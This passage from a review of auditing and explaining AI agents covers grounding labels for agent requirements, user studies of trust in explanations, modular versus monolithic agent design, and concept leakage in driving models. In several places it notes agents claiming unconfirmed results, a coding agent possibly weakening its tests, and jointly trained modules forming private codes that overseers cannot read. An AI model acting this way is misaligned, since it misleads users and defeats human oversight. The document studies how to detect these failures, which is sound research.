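| Explanation | "I chose the €310 flight because the €190 one lands at 20:15, after your 18:00 deadline." | The payment tool checked the price at 09:13 without logging it | The log can't show whether a manager approved paying €130 more than the cancelled ticket's €180 |
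| Linked evidence | The traveller's message about the deadline; both arrival times | The payment entry; the airline's record of the price query | The approval request and the reply, which has no name or role |
| Verification | A program matched both times to the search results | A test payment reproduced the missing entry | The hash chain is intact; the approval tool's own records are still to be checked |

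A packet should state which check its author made, because some checks give stronger evidence than others. Matching the arrival times to the search results shows that the traveller's explanation agrees with the log. A rerun without the note about the deadline gives stronger evidence. A rubric flag is the weakest of the three, since it records a judge's reading of the trace. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their own analysis and did not test whether it helps readers.

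### Building the explanation from requirements

Vineis and colleagues developed a method that produces the first two parts of such a packet automatically. It first builds a structured report, in which each positive finding points to a place in the trace, and only then writes the explanation.

1. A program converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps and separates the agent's own text from what the environment returned.
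2. An LLM splits the user's goal into requirements that are small enough to check separately. Some concern the content of the answer, others its format.
3. At each step, an LLM proposes whether the agent acts as if each requirement were met, judging by the agent's next action. It also proposes whether any evidence supports the requirement. *Internal* evidence comes from the agent's own notes and tool inputs, and *external* evidence from tool outputs and other feedback.
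4. Ordinary code discards every proposal without a valid pointer into the trace, then derives a label for each requirement.
5. An LLM writes the explanation from this report alone.

The label for requirement $r$ at step $t$ depends on three yes-or-no values:

$$\gamma_t(r) = f\bigl(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon_t^{\text{int}}(r),\ \epsilon_t^{\text{ext}}(r)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is 1 if the agent acts as if the requirement were met. One $\epsilon$ value is 1 if internal evidence supports the requirement being met, and the other is 1 if external evidence does. The three values have $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations.

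Suppose the user in the dental errand had asked for an appointment with Dr Okafor. The practice has two dentists, and its booking page lists only free times. After reading the page, the agent requests Thursday at 15:00. By booking, it treats the requirement about the dentist as met, so $\beta = 1$. Its notes and request contain only the day and time, so there is no internal evidence. The page names no dentist, so there is no external evidence either. The combination 1, 0, 0 has the label "ungrounded".

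The LLM could use that label to write, "I booked Thursday at 15:00, but I found nothing to show that this slot is with Dr Okafor." If it summarized only the actions, it would report a successful booking. The other labels would apply if the agent had behaved differently or found other evidence.

| Acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | In the dental errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
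| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The page names Dr Okafor, the agent notes it and books |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Only the agent's notes name Dr Okafor, and it books |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The page names Dr Okafor, and the agent books without noting it |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Nothing names the dentist, so the agent asks the practice |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Nothing names the dentist, but the agent books |
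| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent's notes name Dr Okafor, but it keeps searching |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The page names Dr Okafor, but the agent keeps searching |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Both name Dr Okafor, but the agent keeps searching |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence, and the last four as mismatches. This makes "self grounded" too reassuring. If the agent had written "Thursday at 15:00 is with Dr Okafor" without any basis, the label would change from a mismatch to an agreement, even though there would be no new information about the dentist. An explanation for users should therefore mark "self grounded" requirements as unconfirmed.

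The labels also don't distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. A page that named the other dentist would produce the same "ungrounded" label as a page with no names, but the user would want to cancel the booking in the first case and call the practice in the second. A builder could add a third value, "contradicted", to the external evidence.

Even a "fully grounded" requirement may not be met, since the page may be out of date. Vineis and colleagues state that their method does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

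### How well the reports matched human ones

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents answering research questions with tools. They built a ReAct agent and a plan-and-act agent and ran both on 116 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 100 from HotpotQA. The remaining 116 traces came from TRAIL, a published collection of another agent's runs on the same GAIA questions. Both of their agents used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also generated all the explanations.

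The method produced an explanation for all 548 traces. When the researchers simply gave the model a trace and asked for an explanation, it failed on 99 of them (18.1%), even with up to 20 attempts per trace. The longest traces exceeded the input limit of the free service the researchers used, so a model with a larger limit would probably fail less often.

For 32 of the traces, a person read the trace and filled in the structured report by hand, with one entry for each requirement at each step. A generated report's score is the share of these entries that it matched. The method's reports scored 0.816, while reports that the model filled in directly from the trace, using the same form, scored 0.061.

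| Agent | Traces checked | Method's score | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

One wrong field made the whole entry count as an error, so a directly prompted report could get most of the fields right and still score close to zero. With 12 traces each, the small gap between ReAct and plan-and-act doesn't show that ReAct agents are easier to explain. TRAIL may have scored lower because its traces mostly contain the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools, which leaves little external evidence to point to.

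People also rated the finished explanations, giving 97% of the method's explanations a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of those from direct prompting. They rated 73% of the direct explanations positively for coverage, but judged 46% of the direct explanations plainly unfaithful to the trace.

An explanation can also accurately reflect a faulty report. When the model filled in the report directly and the method's last step then turned it into prose, 90% of the explanations agreed with the report, but only 55% received a positive overall rating. Comparing an explanation only with its source report would not reveal this problem.

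An LLM judge was a poor substitute for the human raters. It missed 22 of the 33 explanations that people had rated poor overall. It did better at the narrower task of comparing each explanation with the method's structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful to the trace. But based on the published percentages, it also flagged about 20 explanations that people had accepted. It could select explanations for review, but a person should make the final decision.

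The human check covered only 12 different questions, and the references used the method's own form. The score of 0.816 therefore shows that the program fills in this form much as a person does, but not that the form contains what a user wants to know. Because only one person filled in each reference, the study also can't show how closely two people would agree.

Another test suggests that organising the evidence first can help more than one small model. Sun and colleagues used ordinary code to arrange an agent's records into a graph that connects requests, actions and responses. They then asked eight models to find the choices that a user should verify. The test covered 100 real coding sessions, and users' later objections determined which choices the models should have found. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the graph, but the best score was only 0.518 out of 1.

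### Satisfaction and trust

User studies of explanations measure at least three things. *Satisfaction* is whether people like an explanation or find it helpful. *Trust* is whether they believe the agent. *Error finding* is whether they reject wrong results and accept right ones. An explanation can improve satisfaction and trust without improving error finding.

Wang and colleagues built XAgen after their interviews, and the evidence for it covers only users' satisfaction and similar impressions. The tool turns the log of a multi-agent workflow into a flowchart, lets users comment on each agent's output, and uses an LLM judge to score the results. Eight people used it to improve two faulty workflows, one that designed a web page and one that wrote a literature review. They rated XAgen higher than raw logs used with a commercial monitoring tool for understanding, usability, helpfulness and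 satisfaction.

Participants liked the flowchart most, and some said the judge directed them quickly to the agent at fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that XAgen helped people locate failures more easily, but they did not measure how long this took or whether the corrections were right. They plan to measure both. Checking the corrections matters because some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into their new instructions for the agents, so a mistake by the judge could end up in the repaired workflow.

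People can like an explanation without noticing that it is wrong. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to compare explanations of what simulated rescue robots were doing. About half of one method's explanations contained invented facts or reasoning. Participants liked these no less than the method's accurate ones, even though they could see what the robot did next.

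Explanations can also raise people's trust in an agent without improving its performance. *Explainable Action Chains in Agentic AI* (Selim, Ali and Cafer, 2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that linked each action to a goal, a reason and an outcome. The 50 participants found the second agent more transparent and trusted it more, but its success at the tasks was not significantly different. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the agent too little before.

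### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Showing people a plan before the agent acts gives them a chance to prevent an error, but they have to recognise the error. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights, to do with an agent based on the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some could edit the plan, some could intervene while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither.

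Three of the plans had flaws and three were sound. Participants' trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was sound, depending on the task and group, but in only 3% to 27% when the plan was flawed. Most people apparently trusted any plan that looked reasonable. Being able to edit the plans did not improve how well their trust matched the plans' quality.

Editing made good plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. It helped with the worst plan, which put two payments into one step, so the agent made only one of them. Editing raised the share of people who completed this task from zero to between 10% and 13%.

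In another task, choosing a trip, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. People couldn't catch this error when reviewing the plan because it hadn't happened yet. Letting them intervene during execution raised success from 6% to 23%. Involvement in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental workload, so a builder should reserve it for steps where a mistake would have serious consequences.

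### Finding errors in a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people can find errors in an agent's trace, in three studies using the web agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent had treated a requirement as met without outside evidence. If it wrote the estimated price in its notes, the method of Vineis and colleagues could label it "self grounded" and report no mismatch.

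The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to see but can hide a mistake within one step, which is a reason for caution about XAgen's most popular feature.

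For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the trace. Participants judged 48 answers with this interface and 48 with the standard one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Standard trace | With linked requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
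| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface helped people find errors faster but not more often. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected with the standard trace. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, but this result is uncertain because it comes from only 11 judgements with each interface.

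The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. A builder could reserve ticks for requirements supported by a tool result or other outside record, and show a question mark when the only support is the agent's account. These studies did not test that rule.

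### Testing an explanation before relying on it

A builder can test explanations by showing people a mixture of right and wrong results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this design for answers to science and mathematics problems. Each participant sees eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats. The researchers can then compare people's trust with whether the answers were correct.

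The builder should report separately how many wrong results people accepted and how many right ones they rejected. When half of the results are wrong, someone who accepts everything is right 50% of the time. In the third study of Magentic-UI, people using the new interface were 77% accurate overall but missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

Questionnaires should also ask about preference and trust separately. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asks participants whether they trust the system and, in a separate question, whether they prefer a full explanation or one that compares the chosen action with an alternative. If users prefer the shorter comparison, a builder can then check whether it makes them trust the agent more and whether they still notice when the agent is wrong.

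For the dental agent, some test runs should include a booking with the wrong dentist, and others a booking with no dentist named. The builder can then record whether users notice the problem, how long they take, and whether they cancel the appointment or phone the practice.

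## Choosing between a modular and a monolithic design

How far a builder divides an agent into modules determines much of what anyone can later explain about it. Dividing an agent creates more records, but it can make the agent slower or less capable, and those records don't always show what drove the agent's decisions.

### Four designs and the records they leave

Agent designs range from a single network that turns sensor data into actions to a group of agents that exchange messages. The table shows what record each design would leave when the parcel robot turns into corridor B to avoid a cart. The data in the middle column pass through the program anyway, so the builder only has to save them.

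| Design | Data that exist without extra work | What the data don't show |
|---|---|---|
| One network from sensor to action | Camera images and motor commands | Whether the network detected the cart |
| One language model in a tool loop | Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results | Whether the reasoning text reports what led to the call |
| Separate modules | The obstacle list, the plan, and each proposed and issued action | How each module computed its output, and anything that bypassed the interfaces |
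| Several agents | Messages between agents, and a separate trace for each | What the whole system knew at a given moment, until somebody joins the traces |

Many systems mix these designs. A robot could use one network to steer, a language model to choose the route, and ordinary code to enforce a speed limit.

### The case for modules, and four objections

Separate modules let a tester check the obstacle list against the corridor, replace a poor detector without touching the planner, and hold the detector's supplier responsible for missed carts. They also allow narrower permissions. Sterling points out that one agent could perform every role, but separate roles limit the damage from a faulty model call because each role sees only the data it needs. None of this helps if a module has no effect, and an audit of 25 named modules found this to be true of every module in one agent.

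One objection to modular designs is that their interfaces lose information. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of self-driving designs, Kapse (2026) notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. The robot's detector might report "cart" when the image also shows a porter about to push the cart away. The builder can add a field for this, but only after realizing it is needed. Passing learned vectors instead would preserve more of the image, but an auditor couldn't read them.

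Errors can also compound across modules. If four modules run in sequence and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four are right in only 81% of runs. But a monolithic agent can make similar mistakes internally, where nobody can intercept them. If checks between the modules catch and correct four out of five errors, each module's output is right 99% of the time, and all four are right in 96% of runs.

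Coordinating modules also takes time and money. When a planner and an executor are separate calls to a language model and both need the same 20,000-token history, the agent processes 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000. A module of ordinary code takes very little of either. It therefore makes sense to separate code from the model first, and to keep model calls together if they need the same context.

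The hardest objection to a modular design is that modules can jointly do something that no single module explains. Sterling's two agents with a shared budget of $100,000 can overspend it by $5,000 even though each follows its own rules. Database researchers call this *write skew*. Checking each agent's log separately would reveal no violation. The remedy is to have both agents propose payments to a single component that checks them against the whole budget.

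### When joint training changes what an interface means

Builders can reduce information loss by training two modules together, so that one learns to pass on what the other needs. But the values passed between them may then no longer mean what their labels suggest. This can happen in *concept bottleneck models*, where one part turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings", and another part uses those scores to predict the answer, such as the species of bird. The scores look like a complete, readable record of what the prediction was based on.

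*Leakage* occurs when the scores carry information that the named concepts do not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the answer as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it, and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

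*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a small example with three independent properties, here called A, B and C. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least two are true. The model has scores for A and B but not for C.

| A and B | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Both true | Yes |
| Both false | No |
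| One true, one false | Yes if C is true, otherwise no |

A and B alone don't determine the answer in half of all cases. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases have one true and one false property, so a quarter of the comparisons are ties. The best possible AUC from A and B is therefore $1 - \frac14 \times \frac12 = 0.875$, and a network trained on the true values of A and B achieved it.

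When the researchers trained both parts of the concept model together, it reached 0.999. It did so by passing information about C through the scores for A and B, each of which predicted C with an AUC of about 0.75. In a simple code of this kind, a score of 0.95 for A would mean "A is true and so is C", and 0.70 would mean "A is true but C is false". A reader would take both scores to mean "A is probably true". The code the network learned was less tidy but had the same effect.

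The parcel robot could develop a similar code if its builder trained perception and planning together on successful deliveries. An auditor might read "corridor A clear: 0.70" as moderate confidence, while the planner has learned to treat 0.70 as a sign that the corridor is narrow. The field would still have the right type, and the perception module could still pass every accuracy test.

Training the parts separately does not fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to score images of handwritten digits for "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained neither. A second model then used only these scores to tell odd digits from even ones. The true labels were "no" for every image, so the expected accuracy was 50%, but the second model reached 69% because the scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a four or a five.

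A stricter approach replaces the scores with yes-or-no values and trains the second part on the true concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this reduces performance, because the two parts can't communicate during training. Builders can also test a design for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after giving every image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image. These labels carry no information about the image they are paired with, so accuracy above chance means information is leaking through the concept layer. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while another, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

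Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because people can rarely list every concept that matters. In a bird recognition task with only 22 named concepts, a model allowed 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the named concepts. Both models recognised the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded properly to corrected concepts, because its training had penalised wrong answers given after the true concepts were filled in. Some leaky models without this training barely responded to corrections.

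An auditor may be able to correct a model without having a full account of its decision. The named concepts can be used to control the more accurate model, but its advantage of almost 26 percentage points comes from information that they do not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the model's explanations are partial and still considers them useful. A builder who also accepts partial explanations should label the interface record as partial.

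### Readable outputs in self-driving cars

Researchers have built self-driving systems across most of this range. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that separately trained modules lose information, accumulate errors and have different objectives. The system it presents, UniAD, has modules for tracking, mapping and prediction, followed by a planner. The modules exchange learned vectors, but they also produce readable boxes, maps and predicted movements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised these tasks around planning.

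One of UniAD's readable outputs directly affects the route. A module predicts which areas other road users will occupy, and a final step adjusts the planned path $\hat\tau$ by choosing the path $\tau$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_t D(\tau_t, O_t)$$

The first term keeps the new path close to the original. The second adds a penalty $D$ when the position $\tau_t$ comes near an area $O_t$ that the system predicts will be occupied at time $t$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the two terms. An auditor could therefore trace a change of course at this step to a particular prediction.

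In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) found that UniAD's scores improved without this step. When they removed both the step and a link from the map to movement prediction, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%. The step had not been part of training and often produced zigzag paths near several objects.

In the driving system PARA-Drive, the planner uses only a shared grid of learned features. The modules for maps, movements and occupancy run alongside the planner, and an operator can switch them off to save time. A screen in the car might show a pedestrian inside a box, but the planner never receives that box. The modules still matter during training, where leaving out occupancy prediction raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, because learning to predict occupancy had improved the shared features. The modules' readable outputs show what somebody can decode from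 those features, which may differ from what the planner used.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much worse the planner performs when it has to rely on readable outputs. They removed the shared grid and gave the planner one kind of information at a time.

| Information given to the planner | Collisions with readable output | Collisions with learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of other road users | 0.97% | 0.14% |
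| Map | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Predicted occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% |

When the planner also had the shared grid, using readable outputs did not consistently make its plans worse. All these results are *open-loop*, meaning that the researchers compared planned paths with recorded drives and the system never controlled a car.

More information from perception does not always make a planner drive better. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) varied how much of this information a planner received and tested its driving in a simulator.

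| Number of scene vectors | Routes completed successfully | Average error in the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The researchers suspect that the planner with 10,000 vectors had learned to react to irrelevant landmarks in its training data. Reducing the vectors to 375 raised success by 21 percentage points but barely changed the path error, so an open-loop test would have missed the improvement. This is a reason to treat PARA-Drive's collision rates with caution. The result also weakens the general objection to narrow interfaces, although the 375 vectors are no more readable than the 10,000.

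Recent research has favoured joint training and fewer readable modules. *UniTeD* (2026) reports a gain of 2.8 points on a driving score when perception and planning share one framework instead of running separately. Holtz and colleagues kept object detection as a training task but dropped the other perception tasks, which had not improved driving in early tests and slowed the system. *Driving on Registers* (2026) criticises systems like UniAD because their many submodules make them hard to deploy.

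Self-driving car companies have been slow to give up intermediate outputs that people can read. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), most deployed systems still use the classical modular design, though industry is beginning to adopt modular systems trained end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that train together and exchange learned vectors, but also output explicit objects and road elements for safety checks. A separate layer verifies each planned path before the car follows it. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) likewise argues for a structured design between separate modules and a single network.

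Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard. Waymo benefits commercially if others accept its conclusion, since Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. The companies' approaches may also differ less than this report suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that plans paths and detects objects and road elements directly from camera data.

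### One language agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single language agent with four multi-agent arrangements in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than the single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. Adding agents also tended to help less, or to reduce performance, once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a task set.

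These results suggest dividing naturally parallel work among several agents. A chain of dependent steps is usually better left to one agent, unless there is another reason to divide it. The results come from 2025 models, and a team has less room to improve on a stronger single agent.

Developers are also training planning and tool use into the model itself. Xu describes training on recorded runs that contain observations, reasoning, tool calls and outcomes, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning on the final result. Other projects keep the planner and executor roles but train them together. Zhu and colleagues cite MATPO, which trains planner-executor pairs to select and call tools.

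Joint training can make a language agent's modules harder to replace and its plans harder to interpret. For example, the small delivery model that Chen and colleagues trained with one memory module did worse with another. A planner and an executor rewarded only for results could also develop private conventions, as the parts of a concept bottleneck model do. "Check the calendar carefully" might come to mean "call the calendar tool twice". Such a reward doesn't keep the wording informative for a human reader, so a builder should repeat any test of the plan's influence after each round of training.

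### Few studies compare explanations

The results so far from driving and language agents show which design crashes less or completes more tasks, but not which one lets a person explain a crash or a mistake. Weng and colleagues say that PARA-Drive does not compromise interpretability, and they show that its maps and predictions are about as accurate as UniAD's. The accuracy of these readable outputs doesn't show that they explain the planner's choices.

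Kapse concludes from a review of the literature that modular driving systems are easier to interpret, but acknowledges that the literature lacks studies directly comparing the interpretability of modular and monolithic designs. Kapse also offers a checklist of 12 criteria for choosing a design. It matched the designs of seven of ten existing systems, counting partial matches, so it partly captures what designers have built, but this comparison didn't test which designs are easiest to audit.

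Evidence on language agents is almost as scarce. Vineis and colleagues found a small difference between ReAct and plan-and-act agents, but they had too few traces to favour either design. Roth and colleagues survey explanation methods but don't compare two versions of the same agent. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but that their behaviour can't yet be audited.

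Researchers could test directly whether modular agents are easier to explain by building the same agent in modular and monolithic versions, planting the same faults in each, and measuring how often and how quickly auditors find the cause. Without such studies, the claim that modular agents are easier to explain rests mainly on the records they can produce. Those records are an advantage, but a builder still has to test whether they are faithful and whether people can use them.

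### What a monolithic agent offers instead

A single language model in a tool loop can be quite auditable. The tool log shows what it did, and the reasoning text suggests why. Recording at a gateway or in the operating system works regardless of how many modules the agent has. But a single-model agent lacks an independent record of how it interpreted its input and which plan it was following.

A driving model can also write reasoning text. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* that this text improves decisions but takes too long to generate one token at a time while driving, so their method generates parts of it in parallel. Generating the text faster does not necessarily make it more faithful, so it still needs the same tests as any other self-report.

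Researchers can also analyse the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. One simple method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact such as "corridor A is blocked" from those numbers. Another is a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates an activation vector $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero, so a researcher can examine the few active directions and try to name them. If a direction is active whenever the model reads about obstacles, the researcher might label it "obstacle", then raise or lower its $f_i$ to see whether the robot's choice changes.

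The intervention matters because probes, labels and PARA-Drive's readable outputs show only that information is present. Labels can also be wrong or too broad, and the sum only approximates $h$, so the part it leaves out may have influenced the choice. The investigator also needs the model's weights, which providers of commercial models usually keep private. An investigator who has the weights and the exact text of the run can recompute the activations later, so the builder doesn't have to store them.

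An agent's decision can also be hard to explain because it may depend on a file the agent wrote ten steps earlier or on old data from a tool. Activations can help explain one model call, but the investigator needs the trace to find which call to examine.

Training can also give a monolithic network some of the controls of a modular one. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 concepts to neurons near the end of an ordinary image network and set those neurons to the true concept values during part of its training. The neurons learned to predict the concepts fairly well (a mean AUC of 0.81) without being trained to do so, and setting them correctly improved the network's answers. A builder could use this approach where a narrow interface would reduce performance too much, if someone can label the concepts in the training data.

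### Choosing from the auditor's questions

A builder can work out where a particular agent needs module boundaries from the questions an auditor will have to answer, but not from the general arguments.

1. List the questions, and the record that would answer each one.
2. Start with one model in a tool loop, and cross off every question that its prompts, tool calls and results already answer.
3. For each remaining question, add the smallest boundary that would answer it. This is often a piece of code between the model and a tool.
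4. Limit what each part can read and change. Sterling suggests listing the data that each task needs, grouping tasks whose lists largely overlap, and checking that no group has access to data its tasks don't use.
5. Compare the divided and undivided agents on the same tasks with the same budget. Then change what crosses each new boundary to test whether it affects the action.
6. Remove any boundary that neither answers a question nor improves the agent.

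Different designs suit the online shop's refund agent and a coding agent. In this example, the coding agent repairs bugs in an isolated copy of a program, and a developer reviews each repair before anyone uses it.

| Agent | Auditor's question | Does a tool loop answer it? | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | What did the agent know about the order? | Yes, from the tool results | Leave with the model |
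| Refund | Did the refund follow the shop's rules? | Only if the log has every field the rules need | Code checks a typed refund request |
| Refund | Who authorised it? | No | The approval tool records the person's role |
| Refund | Could the agent have paid without approval? | No | Only a separate payment module holds the password |
| Coding | What did the agent change? | Yes, by comparing the files before and after | Leave with the model |
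| Coding | Does the repair work? | Partly, because the agent may have weakened the tests | Run protected tests outside the agent |
| Coding | Did it affect anything else? | Not if its scripts bypass the tools | Record system activity around the isolated copy |

The refund agent needs three boundaries but only one language model. The model talks to the customer and fills in a request with the order number, amount and reason. Code checks the request, a person approves it if the rules require approval, and the payment module sends the money. The typed request will leave out details that don't fit its fields, such as unusual circumstances. A free-text note, which the code ignores, can give those details to the person who approves the refund.

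The coding agent can stay monolithic. Its planning, editing and debugging all depend on the same files and on each other's results, and extra agents have tended to hurt performance on this kind of work. The developer can judge the repair without knowing exactly how the model produced it, and can use the reasoning text as a source of hypotheses. If the company later lets the agent install its repairs on live servers, the auditor will also need to know who approved each installation. The builder should then add a separate installation module with its own password and approval record, and can leave the rest of the agent as it is.
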